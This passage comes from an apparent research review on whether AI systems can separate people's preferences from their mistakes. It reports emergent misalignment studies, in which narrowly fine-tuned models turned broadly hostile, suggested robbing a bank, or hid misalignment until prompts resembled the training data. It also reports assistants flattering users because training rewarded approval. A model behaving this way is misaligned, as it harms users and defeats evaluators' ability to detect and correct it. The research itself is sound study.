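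In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when the model received only a score for each answer instead of examples to imitate. Because a score carries little information, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already represented the broad trait and that training only had to strengthen it.

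They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then artificially strengthened those whose activity had increased most. The feature that most influenced misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed them. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm.

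Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains. Villains are likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to act like a villain in other ways too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature led one model to give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, while fine-tuning never produced more than 35 per cent. Among a million web documents, those that activated such features most often told stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. If labels for human behaviour work in the same way, their format may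 matter as much as their content.

### Is it really a character?

Nadaf had a model process the same answers twice, once after telling it that the speaker was reckless and once after telling it that the speaker was cautious. The resulting difference in the model's internal activity was partly the same across four unrelated subjects, and it was present before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing this shared part throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Nadaf used only one model. When he fine-tuned on code, the models trained on the security-course version gave slightly more misaligned answers than the others, contrary to the original finding.

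Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts a villain's character. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They found no such pattern when they told a model to act as a villain. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

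If Li and colleagues are right, a model applies what it learned to prompts that resemble its training data, whether or not they belong to the category that people had in mind. An algorithm trained on labelled biases in shopping might then recognise other mistakes about prices but miss the same mistakes in a marriage. Both explanations could be partly right, since training might strengthen a character most for prompts that resemble the data.

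Even harmless examples can have a similar effect. In *Position* (2026), fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences produced 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.88 per cent). Li and colleagues give a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos as an example from a set of unpopular tastes. An algorithm that associated odd tastes with wrongdoing would be bad at identifying which odd acts are preferences.

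The percentages in these experiments should be read with caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rate can change considerably when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that a single rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### How few examples reverse it

The effect seemed easy to undo. Wang and colleagues misaligned a model with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers almost to zero, though a table in the paper gives 200. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

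The reversal was less complete than it appeared in these tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models did well on the usual test questions, but gave misaligned answers again when prompted to answer in the form of a piece of code.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start also hid the problem. In one experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were fish recipes that contained poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a person who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent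 of this model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for code formatting.

Armstrong expected corrections to help until the algorithm reached an area without labels. Here the good examples corrected the model's behaviour in some contexts, but it still failed in those that resembled the bad examples. A test that left out those contexts would have missed these failures.

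### What each side can take from this

Emergent misalignment supports the optimist on one point. Examples from a narrow subject can bring out a broad trait that nobody described in the labels, because the model has already learned that trait from text. The 6,000 examples that produced this effect are far more than "a few", but the 120 that largely reversed it come closer. A single internal feature can also strengthen or weaken the trait, which counts against the idea that everything in such a model is inseparably mixed together.

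This result also supports the pessimist because training brought out a trait that the examples did not show. Each example showed insecure code or bad advice, but the model also became hostile to people. This was a reasonable generalisation, since somebody who secretly sabotages a customer's program may well be malicious. But other traits also fitted the examples, and the researchers discovered which one the model had learned by asking it about other subjects.

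Labels for biases could go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on fifty short accounts of people making mistakes, each with an expert's explanation of the error. The model might learn to recognise mistakes, or to write like a critic who finds fault with everyone. Either would fit all fifty examples, but a model that had learned to write like the critic would also find fault with the angler who returns his fish and the widow who sets a place for her husband. Adding examples of sensible behaviour would help, but the fish recipes suggest the model might then be critical only in contexts resembling the first fifty.

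### Labels from the model itself

Another approach is to have the model produce the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, present a method that starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and repeatedly adds and revises labels to increase

score = α × predictability − contradictions.

Predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Labels are predictable if they follow a concept the model knows. But they would also be predictable if every example had the same label, so the method subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

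Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels for recognising true answers to questions that people often get wrong and for recognising correct maths solutions. It worked better than training on ordinary human labels for judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. If the model learned an equally clear concept of a mistake from its pretraining text, this method might need no labels.

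Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method could not do. They imagined somebody who prefers poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than guesses because nothing in the poems or the question revealed this preference, though one sentence explaining it would presumably have been enough for the model to label the poems correctly. The method can find concepts that are common in what people write, but not one person's unusual preferences.

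A harder problem arises when the examples fit several familiar concepts. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used statements that differed both in truth and in political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt told the model to judge truth. On comments from a news site, the methods tended to pick up toxicity instead of other features. For biases, the more noticeable concept might be whether an act turned out badly or whether the writer disapproves of it.

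Canavan and colleagues also tried training on labels for an easier task, such as comparing the sizes of numbers, and applying the result to harder ones. This was unreliable, both alone and combined with methods that use no labels. But comparing numbers is very different from judging political statements. An expert's label for an easy case that involves human choice, such as a badly priced box of money, might carry over better to other choices. The experiments also gave the methods no labels for the harder task itself. A few of these, such as labels on true statements from both left and right, could have ruled out political leaning.

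The method's check for contradictions would also be harder to write for human behaviour. Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right, but one choice can reflect both a preference and a bias, as the students' offers for chocolates did. Without a good check, a set of labels could be free of contradictions and still be systematically wrong.

### Why a character is not enough

Politeness, sarcasm and malice are traits of the writer. Learning them helps a model predict text, because a writer who is sarcastic in one paragraph will probably be sarcastic in the next. Whether an act reflects a preference, a belief or a bias depends on the person acting, and can change from one act to the next. For example, a polite narrator and a sarcastic one could both describe the woman who takes a useless drug without revealing whether she believes it works or likes its side-effects.

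Fine-tuning a model to bring out a kind character would not settle this either. A swindler who wants to sell her more of the drug and a friend who wants to help her have an equal need to know whether she believes in it. Fine-tuning might therefore change the model's character from swindler to friend without making it any better at working out what she wants.

Truth is more useful than character here. A model that could recognise true statements about people could judge "She took the drug because she believed it worked" without learning a new category. But Wen and colleagues tested truth on questions with agreed answers. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, no method reliably gave confident answers to the maths while staying uncertain about the politics. A model with this weakness might classify a buyer's lower offer to a rude seller as a mistake,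 as confidently as it would mark a sum.

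## Whether language models tell preferences from beliefs and mistakes

Language models have been trained on much of the text that Armstrong had in mind. If the optimistic scenario is right, they should be good at distinguishing people's preferences from their mistakes. Researchers have tested parts of this ability by asking models to predict people's choices, infer preferences from choices, and track what someone believes.

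### Predicting which gamble people take

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five language models which of two gambles a person would choose. They compared the models' answers with people's real choices on 9,831 problems, each faced by at least 15 people. They also compared the models' answers with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher *expected value*, or average payout. A 50 per cent chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so the rule selects it over a certain $40.

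The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Who made the choice or prediction | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People themselves | – | 0.48 |

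GPT-4o followed the rule much more closely than Llama-3-70B did, but it was no better at predicting people. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which compared each model's answer of "A" or "B" with the share of people who chose A. Even a model that always picked the majority's choice would not score 1. But asking for the share directly didn't help. GPT-4o's correlation with people was then 0.58, and its correlation with the rule was still 0.85.

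Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions didn't closely match either people's choices or the rule. GPT-4-Turbo seemed to weigh the probabilities correctly most of the time and ignore them at other times. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

The prompts may have contributed to these results by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which invites a calculation. Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, that editors remove mistakes from books and articles before models are trained on them. If so, the training text contains too few of the mistakes that Armstrong's algorithm must learn to recognise, although psychology papers describe many of them.

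The experiment shows that models mispredict people's choices, but it doesn't show whether the models confuse preferences with mistakes. Someone who takes the certain $40 may dislike risk or may have misjudged the gamble, and Oprea and his critics still disagree about which is more common. If a model wrongly predicts that she will gamble, it could be wrong about her preferences or about how well she evaluates the gamble.

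### Inferring wants from choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, using an experiment that Jern and colleagues had run on people in 2017. Participants saw 47 decisions in which somebody chose one group of candies over others. They ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy, X.

Psychologists often explain such rankings by assuming that the chooser is noisily rational and picks option *j* with probability

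P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ), summed over all options *k*,

where *U*ⱼ is the total value of the candies in that option. Suppose candies A and B are worth 1 each, and X is worth either 1 or 3. Someone picks X over A and B together with probability 0.73 if X is worth 3 and 0.27 if it is worth 1, so this choice favours the higher value by a factor of 2.7. Picking X over A alone favours it by a factor of only 1.8. The first choice is therefore better evidence of a liking for X.

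GPT-4o compared the decisions two at a time, reasoning step by step, and its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the correlation was 0.87. In that harder version, people's rankings fitted the rational formulas less well, and GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's than to any of the formulas.

This result favours the optimist, since GPT-4o, without a labelled set made for the purpose, interpreted choices much as people do. But nobody in the task picked up the wrong candy or had a false belief about how X tasted, so it was right to treat every choice as evidence of what the person wanted. That approach would fail on the man who mistakenly walks to a closed café.

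People often take this approach too. Jern and colleagues found that people interpreted decisions as if the chooser were almost perfectly rational, and Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that models' predictions are closer to how people expect others to behave than to how they actually behave. They didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so they couldn't check whether the models exaggerate people's rationality more than people do. If people and models make the same error, labels from ordinary people may do little to correct it.

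### Choices by newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Evidence about newer models comes mostly from the models' own choices. This evidence is indirect, but in the 2024 tests the models' own choices were about as rational as the choices they predicted people would make.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that step-by-step reasoning still pushes models towards maximising expected value. Qwen3-4B, a small model they studied closely, judged gambles by their stated odds and payoffs and showed little loss aversion, though it strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds. Prompting a model to imagine mild fear made it refuse every gamble, whereas fear tends only to make people more cautious. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also found that models generally choose in line with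 expected utility.

Models can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of products such as jam. They tested a theory in which the value of a jar is

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

and the setting changes the two weights. According to the theory, people who think of the jam as a treat give more weight to quality and less to price than people who think of it as a routine purchase.

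All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the description suggested pleasure, on average more than twice as often. The theory predicts that such descriptions also make models less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could measure these sensitivities in ten of the models and found both changes in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description.

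For example, suppose the premium jam costs £2 more than the standard one and scores 20 points higher for quality. A shopper whose weights are 1 per quality point and 12 per pound buys the standard jar, because the extra quality adds 20 points and the extra price subtracts 24. Calling the jam a treat might cut her weight on price to 9, or leave her weights unchanged and add a flat 5 points to the premium jar. Either change makes her switch to the premium jar. If the price gap then grows to £2.20, she keeps buying the premium jar in the first case (20 against 19.8) but goes back to the standard one in the second (25 against 26.4).

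If a model predicted people's choices from what it would choose itself, it might correctly predict that a shopper will switch but be wrong about why.

### Centaur

Training on human choices makes models much better at predicting people. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on written-out versions of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The fine-tuning trained the model to predict only people's responses, not the text of the instructions.

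Binz and colleagues trained a model, Centaur, on data from nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur gave the responses of these remaining participants an average probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for specialised models from psychology (geometric averages calculated from the reported scores). It also predicted responses better than both when an experiment's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a gambling task gained a third option. It predicted answers to logic puzzles better than Llama did, although its training data included no experiments on logical reasoning.

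None of this separates preferences from biases. If Centaur predicted that Nora would eat the cake, the prediction would be equally accurate whether she wants cake or is giving in to temptation. A perfect version of Centaur would give us her full policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes is known.

Centaur's critics have a related complaint. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can look equivalent if researchers compare only their outputs.

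Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. Fine-tuning also made the model's internal activity better at predicting people's brain activity, which suggests that Centaur captures something about what happens in people's heads. But predicting brain activity doesn't show which parts of it are preferences, so Armstrong's problem of labelling the parts remains.

The specialised models predict less well, but they do break behaviour into components. Prospect theory, for example, has one set of parameters for how much people value money and another for how they distort probabilities. Somebody still has to decide whether the distortion is a mistake, and the parameters may not describe real parts of the mind. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits an extended version of prospect theory to risky choices, treats the parameters as a compact summary of behaviour rather than a definitive mechanism.

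### Stories about false beliefs

Telling a person's beliefs from the facts is a more limited skill, and psychologists have a standard test for it. A boy puts his chocolate in a drawer, and while he is out, his sister moves it to a cupboard. Someone who understands false beliefs will expect him to look in the drawer when he comes back.

Researchers have disagreed about whether language models understand such stories. In their review, Liu and colleagues cite Kosinski (2023) as evidence that models have a theory of mind, and Sap and colleagues (2022) and Ullman (2023) as evidence that they don't. Ullman reported that models failed after trivial alterations to the tests. A small change can reverse the right answer. If the cupboard has a glass door, for example, the boy may see the chocolate as he walks in, but a model that has memorised the usual story will still answer "the drawer". Other researchers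 have since tested models with automatically generated stories or deliberately misleading ones. All these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how often current models fail.

Even a perfect score on these stories would show only part of the skill that Armstrong's algorithm needs. In the chocolate story, we are told where the chocolate is and assume that the boy wants it, so we only have to infer his belief. For the woman who takes a useless drug, we have to infer both what she believes and what she wants, and each inference depends on the other.

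A model may also have correct information about someone's mind and misuse it. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) gives an example from a test of vision-language models, which process images as well as text. One model received a list of two characters' preferences, feelings and positions. The list gave Marie's preference for the other character as 50 per cent, on a scale that included negative numbers. The model treated this as neutral instead of moderately positive, perhaps because 50 is the midpoint of an ordinary percentage scale. An algorithm with this fault could extract the right preferences from a book and still serve people badly.

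### Finding beliefs inside a model

Researchers have made some progress in separating beliefs, preferences and failures to act on them when the agent is a language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines which of the three best explains bad moves by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The paper analyses 200 attempts, totalling 3,194 steps, at a task in a small grid world. The grid is so simple that the best move at each step is known exactly.

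The paper uses simple classifiers called *probes* to read the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about a move, the probes classified with 100 per cent accuracy whether it had a key and whether a door was open, even in situations absent from their training data. After the model reasoned, their accuracy fell to about 89 per cent. The information may have moved to a part of the model's activity that the probes did not read, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model had lost it.

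This resembles what Armstrong called labelled white-box access, and it works well for a fact such as whether a door is open. But the researchers could train and check their probes because they knew the true state of the grid and the best move at every step, and nobody has such a record for a person. The researchers also used the probes to find gpt-oss-20b's own information about the grid, whereas Armstrong's algorithm would need to represent what somebody else believes, including when that person is wrong.

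A model's choices alone leave its preferences ambiguous, because they may also reflect its beliefs or mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together. It infers several language models' preferences from their responses outside a set of games, then compares these with how the models played the final round of each game, when there were no later moves to plan for. The models earned more for themselves than their earlier responses suggested. In one game, two of them left their partners with little, although their earlier responses suggested a more balanced split. As with Nora's salad and cake, we need a further assumption to decide whether the models' earlier responses or their play in the games shows what they prefer.

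### The missing sorting test

None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell preferences from beliefs and biases. A direct test would describe unfamiliar behaviour to the model, such as a shopper picking the worse umbrella whenever the shop assistant is left-handed, and ask whether the behaviour reflects a preference, a belief or a bias. There may be no published study of this kind.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) comes fairly close to testing whether models can tell preferences from beliefs, but its researchers made the distinction themselves. They divided 16 questions from cognitive psychology into preference-based and belief-based ones, then recorded whether each model's answer was rational, human-like or neither. The models gave rational answers more than half the time on most belief-based questions, and human-like answers more than half the time on many preference-based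 ones. So models lean towards rational answers about gambles and probabilities, but not on every kind of question.

The paper's division also shows that a sorting test would be hard to mark. The paper counts *probability weighting*, the tendency to give small chances too much weight and large ones too little, as preference-based, but Oprea's results with boxes of money suggest that it is mostly an error. A model that called it a bias would be marked wrong if the answer key followed the paper and right if it followed Oprea's results.

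Researchers could avoid such disputes by using cases in which later evidence changes the verdict. They could adapt the experiment by Bohren and colleagues, changing the groups and numbers so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They would first give the model only the workers' scores and the employers' lower offers to one group, and ask for the likely cause. They would then add that the employers had expected lower scores from that group, and ask again. If the model could separate tastes from beliefs, its first answer should be uncertain and its second should move towards "false belief". If it gave the same confident answer both times, it would not be basing that answer on the employers' expectations.

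### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In everyday use, language models often give sensible answers to questions about right and wrong. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI would be hard to control. As he read them, MIRI's researchers had expected programmers to struggle both to specify a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to make an AI care about maximising it. He thought GPT-4 showed that specifying the function was easier than MIRI had suggested.

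Barnett's main example comes from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. A man wishes for his mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be further from it, and a genie grants the wish literally by throwing her out. GPT-4 would understand that he wants her safe. Barnett proposed that people could soon ask a more advanced model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He stressed that people could inspect these answers, rather than having them hidden inside the model.

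He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them. Many readers still thought he was making the second claim, and a year later he said he had been careless with his language.

According to Barnett, MIRI usually replies that making an AI care about human values was always the hard part. He responds by quoting a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* also discusses open problems in learning values from labelled data, so MIRI had considered difficulties like those Armstrong describes.

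Defenders of MIRI's view argued that caring might be harder to teach than understanding, because false beliefs about people lead to bad predictions, which training will correct, while a model with the wrong goals can predict just as well as one with the right goals. An opponent answered that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct as well as bad predictions. The defenders replied that good conduct in training might come from a different goal that happens to lead to the same actions.

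This argument about caring is irrelevant to Armstrong's two scenarios, because a machine needs to tell what people want from what they do by mistake, whether its goal is to help them or swindle them.

If Barnett is right that a model can learn from text which outcomes people value, then reading must teach it something about preferences before anyone has labelled a set of preferences, beliefs and biases. That counts against the strongest version of Armstrong's circle, in which a library is useless to a learner without good categories. GPT-4's developers also trained it on human feedback, so its good judgment isn't evidence of what reading alone can teach, although that feedback wasn't specific training in telling preferences from mistakes.

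The claim supports the optimistic scenario less than it may seem to, because judging outcomes is easier than explaining actions. Nearly everyone wants their mother to leave a burning building alive, so a model can give the right answer without any information about the person who asks. But it can't work out why a particular woman takes a useless drug from what nearly everyone wants.

One commenter thought the two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI's researchers often meant what people would endorse after long and well-informed reflection. We need the decomposition to get from the first to the second, because we have to remove the effects of false beliefs and mistakes. Barnett regarded the second meaning as an ideal to hope for and thought matching an average person's judgment was a reasonable standard.

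That standard would include people's errors about one another. If people read too much rationality into each other's choices, as the candy experiment suggests, a model that matched them would sometimes treat a mistake as a preference. Such a model might still be good enough for running errands, but it would fall short of what Christiano had in mind, a machine that helps people better than they could help themselves, because that would require detecting mistakes that most people miss.

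Using a model's answers as a value function would also test them harder than conversation does. MIRI had warned about *edge instantiation*, where a machine searching for the highest-scoring outcome finds an extreme one that its programmers never considered. Users mostly ask about ordinary situations, and a model has read about many similar cases. A powerful optimiser would search through far stranger situations, including any that the model mistakenly rates as excellent. Those misjudged situations are the adversarial examples that Armstrong expected in the pessimistic scenario.

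## Observations of deployed assistants and recommender systems

Deployed AI systems already learn what people want from enormous numbers of ratings and clicks. Developers reward assistants for answers people prefer, and social media platforms rank posts by how likely users are to react. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that both practices treat people as roughly rational and do not account for errors that consistently lean one way. The systems may therefore learn such errors as preferences.

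### How flattery earns reward

To train an assistant by RLHF, developers first use people's comparisons of answers to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. They usually assume that these people are noisily rational, so the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of choosing the higher-scoring one. Developers adjust the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

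Suppose a man asks whether his restaurant plan is sound, and one answer praises it while another points out that he forgot to budget for rent. If 60 per cent of labellers choose the praise, the reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. An assistant that only maximises the score will praise every such plan, even though 40 per cent of labellers preferred the criticism. Penalising the assistant for departing from its original way of writing weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

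Confidence can earn reward too. If labellers check the facts in only a quarter of comparisons and otherwise pick whichever answer sounds surer, a confident wrong answer will beat a hesitant right one three times in four, and the reward model will score it 1.1 points higher. Long answers also gain if labellers take length as a sign of care. The reward model treats whatever labellers tend to choose as better, even though they don't want to be misled.

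### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

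A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher overall than an honest one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the main signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the main signal has 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

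Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement by OpenAI that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

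The episode shows that a company can be wrong when it treats approval as evidence of what people want. It is weaker evidence that people's wants are hard to separate from their mistakes, because people noticed the flattery within days and, according to OpenAI, another signal had been restraining it. OpenAI fixed the problem by going back to an earlier model, so the episode doesn't show whether a few corrections would have been enough. Outsiders can't repeat the training to check OpenAI's account.

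### How much assistants flatter people

Assistants flattered users both before and after that update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found larger language models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues studied this behaviour in five assistants. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 on 30 tasks in which people already leaned towards one option. Its main measure is whether an assistant gives more considerations for that option than against it. Separate ratings of agreement and flattery, pooled across the two models, also indicated sycophancy on average.

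The share of supporting reasons can mislead, because a good adviser would also give more reasons for a leaning that was sensible. ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect the self-image users want, includes a better check, which is whether models affirm both sides of a moral conflict. According to *When the market asks no price*, they did so in 48 per cent of cases. An assistant that supports whoever is asking is a problem regardless of who was right. On questions of moral judgment, models also protected users' self-image up to 46 percentage points more than people did.

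Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that leading models were 50 per cent more sycophantic than people, and affirmed users' actions even in cases of manipulation or deception. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* adds that flattering answers in their experiments could make people less willing to repair a conflict and more likely to trust and prefer the model. A developer who trained a model on these people's ratings would therefore reward flattery.

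A pleasant answer need not exploit a bias. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three facets, and people seemed to welcome one of them, excitement about their views, while excessive deference put them off. The would-be restaurateur may enjoy the praise and also want to know about the rent. His thumbs-up records that he liked the answer, but not whether he would still have liked it after learning what it left out.

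These measurements also suggest that models have a usable concept of flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the conversations, and both people and models can apply the Social Sycophancy Scale. So an assistant may flatter users because training rewarded flattery, even if the assistant could recognise it when asked. One reason for caution is that most studies measure sycophancy without asking people whether they perceive it (*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, 2025).

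### What Twitter users said they wanted

In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this engagement with what 806 users said they wanted. That February, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

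The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about their political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

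Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide. For political tweets, though, they preferred seeing the latest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so what kept people there was not always what they said they wanted.

Calling the difference between users' clicks and their survey answers a bias means trusting the survey over the clicks. But the survey answers may be misleading, since a user may reply to an infuriating tweet because he enjoys an argument and then be embarrassed to admit it.

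Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the survey answers. The resulting selection was less angry and also less partisan, though mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other. If wanting to hear mostly from one's own side is a bias, ranking by stated preferences would preserve it.

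### Quick choices and slow ones

Besides dislike and false beliefs, discrimination can come from haste. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, proposed that people favour their own group more when they choose automatically than when they deliberate, and that an algorithm trained on automatic choices will therefore learn more bias. In their model,

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*(1 − *bg*))),

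where *u* is how much the user values a post, *g* is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the bias, which is larger for quick choices. Suppose a user values two posts equally, with *u* = 1. She clicks on the one from her own group 73 per cent of the time. She clicks on the other 71 per cent of the time if she deliberates and *b* is 0.1, but only 62 per cent if she hurries and *b* is 0.5. An algorithm that sees only hurried clicks will conclude that she values the second post less.

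They first tested this with 981 people, who each chose four films from a list. Every film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signalled a race and gender. Some people had fifteen minutes and a slow timer, while others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested their own group, a difference that could easily be chance. People in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely to do so.

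The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices and had both rank films for the same new people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about 1 place for the algorithm trained on slower choices.

In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no statistically significant preference for their own group in either condition, and the estimated preference was slightly smaller when they hurried. Yet the algorithms again ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on slower ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices, which makes small differences between groups easier to detect. Ranking also magnifies these differences, in the same way that a system can turn a 60 per cent preference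 for praise into praise every time. But a small difference in the training data may be due to chance, and an algorithm would magnify that too.

### Friends' posts on Facebook

Agan and colleagues next studied two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. People mostly scroll past the posts without much thought, and in a survey of 300 users, they reported deliberating more about the suggested friends.

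In the United States, 662 Facebook users rated how much they wanted to see the posts by people that appeared in the first 60 items of their News Feed. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see equally. The researchers also recorded friend suggestions for 436 users, where they detected no such difference and could rule out one larger than about 0.2 places. They found a similar pattern when they compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India. News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher, while friend suggestions showed no detectable difference, though with the smaller sample the researchers could not rule out one of up to 0.84 places.

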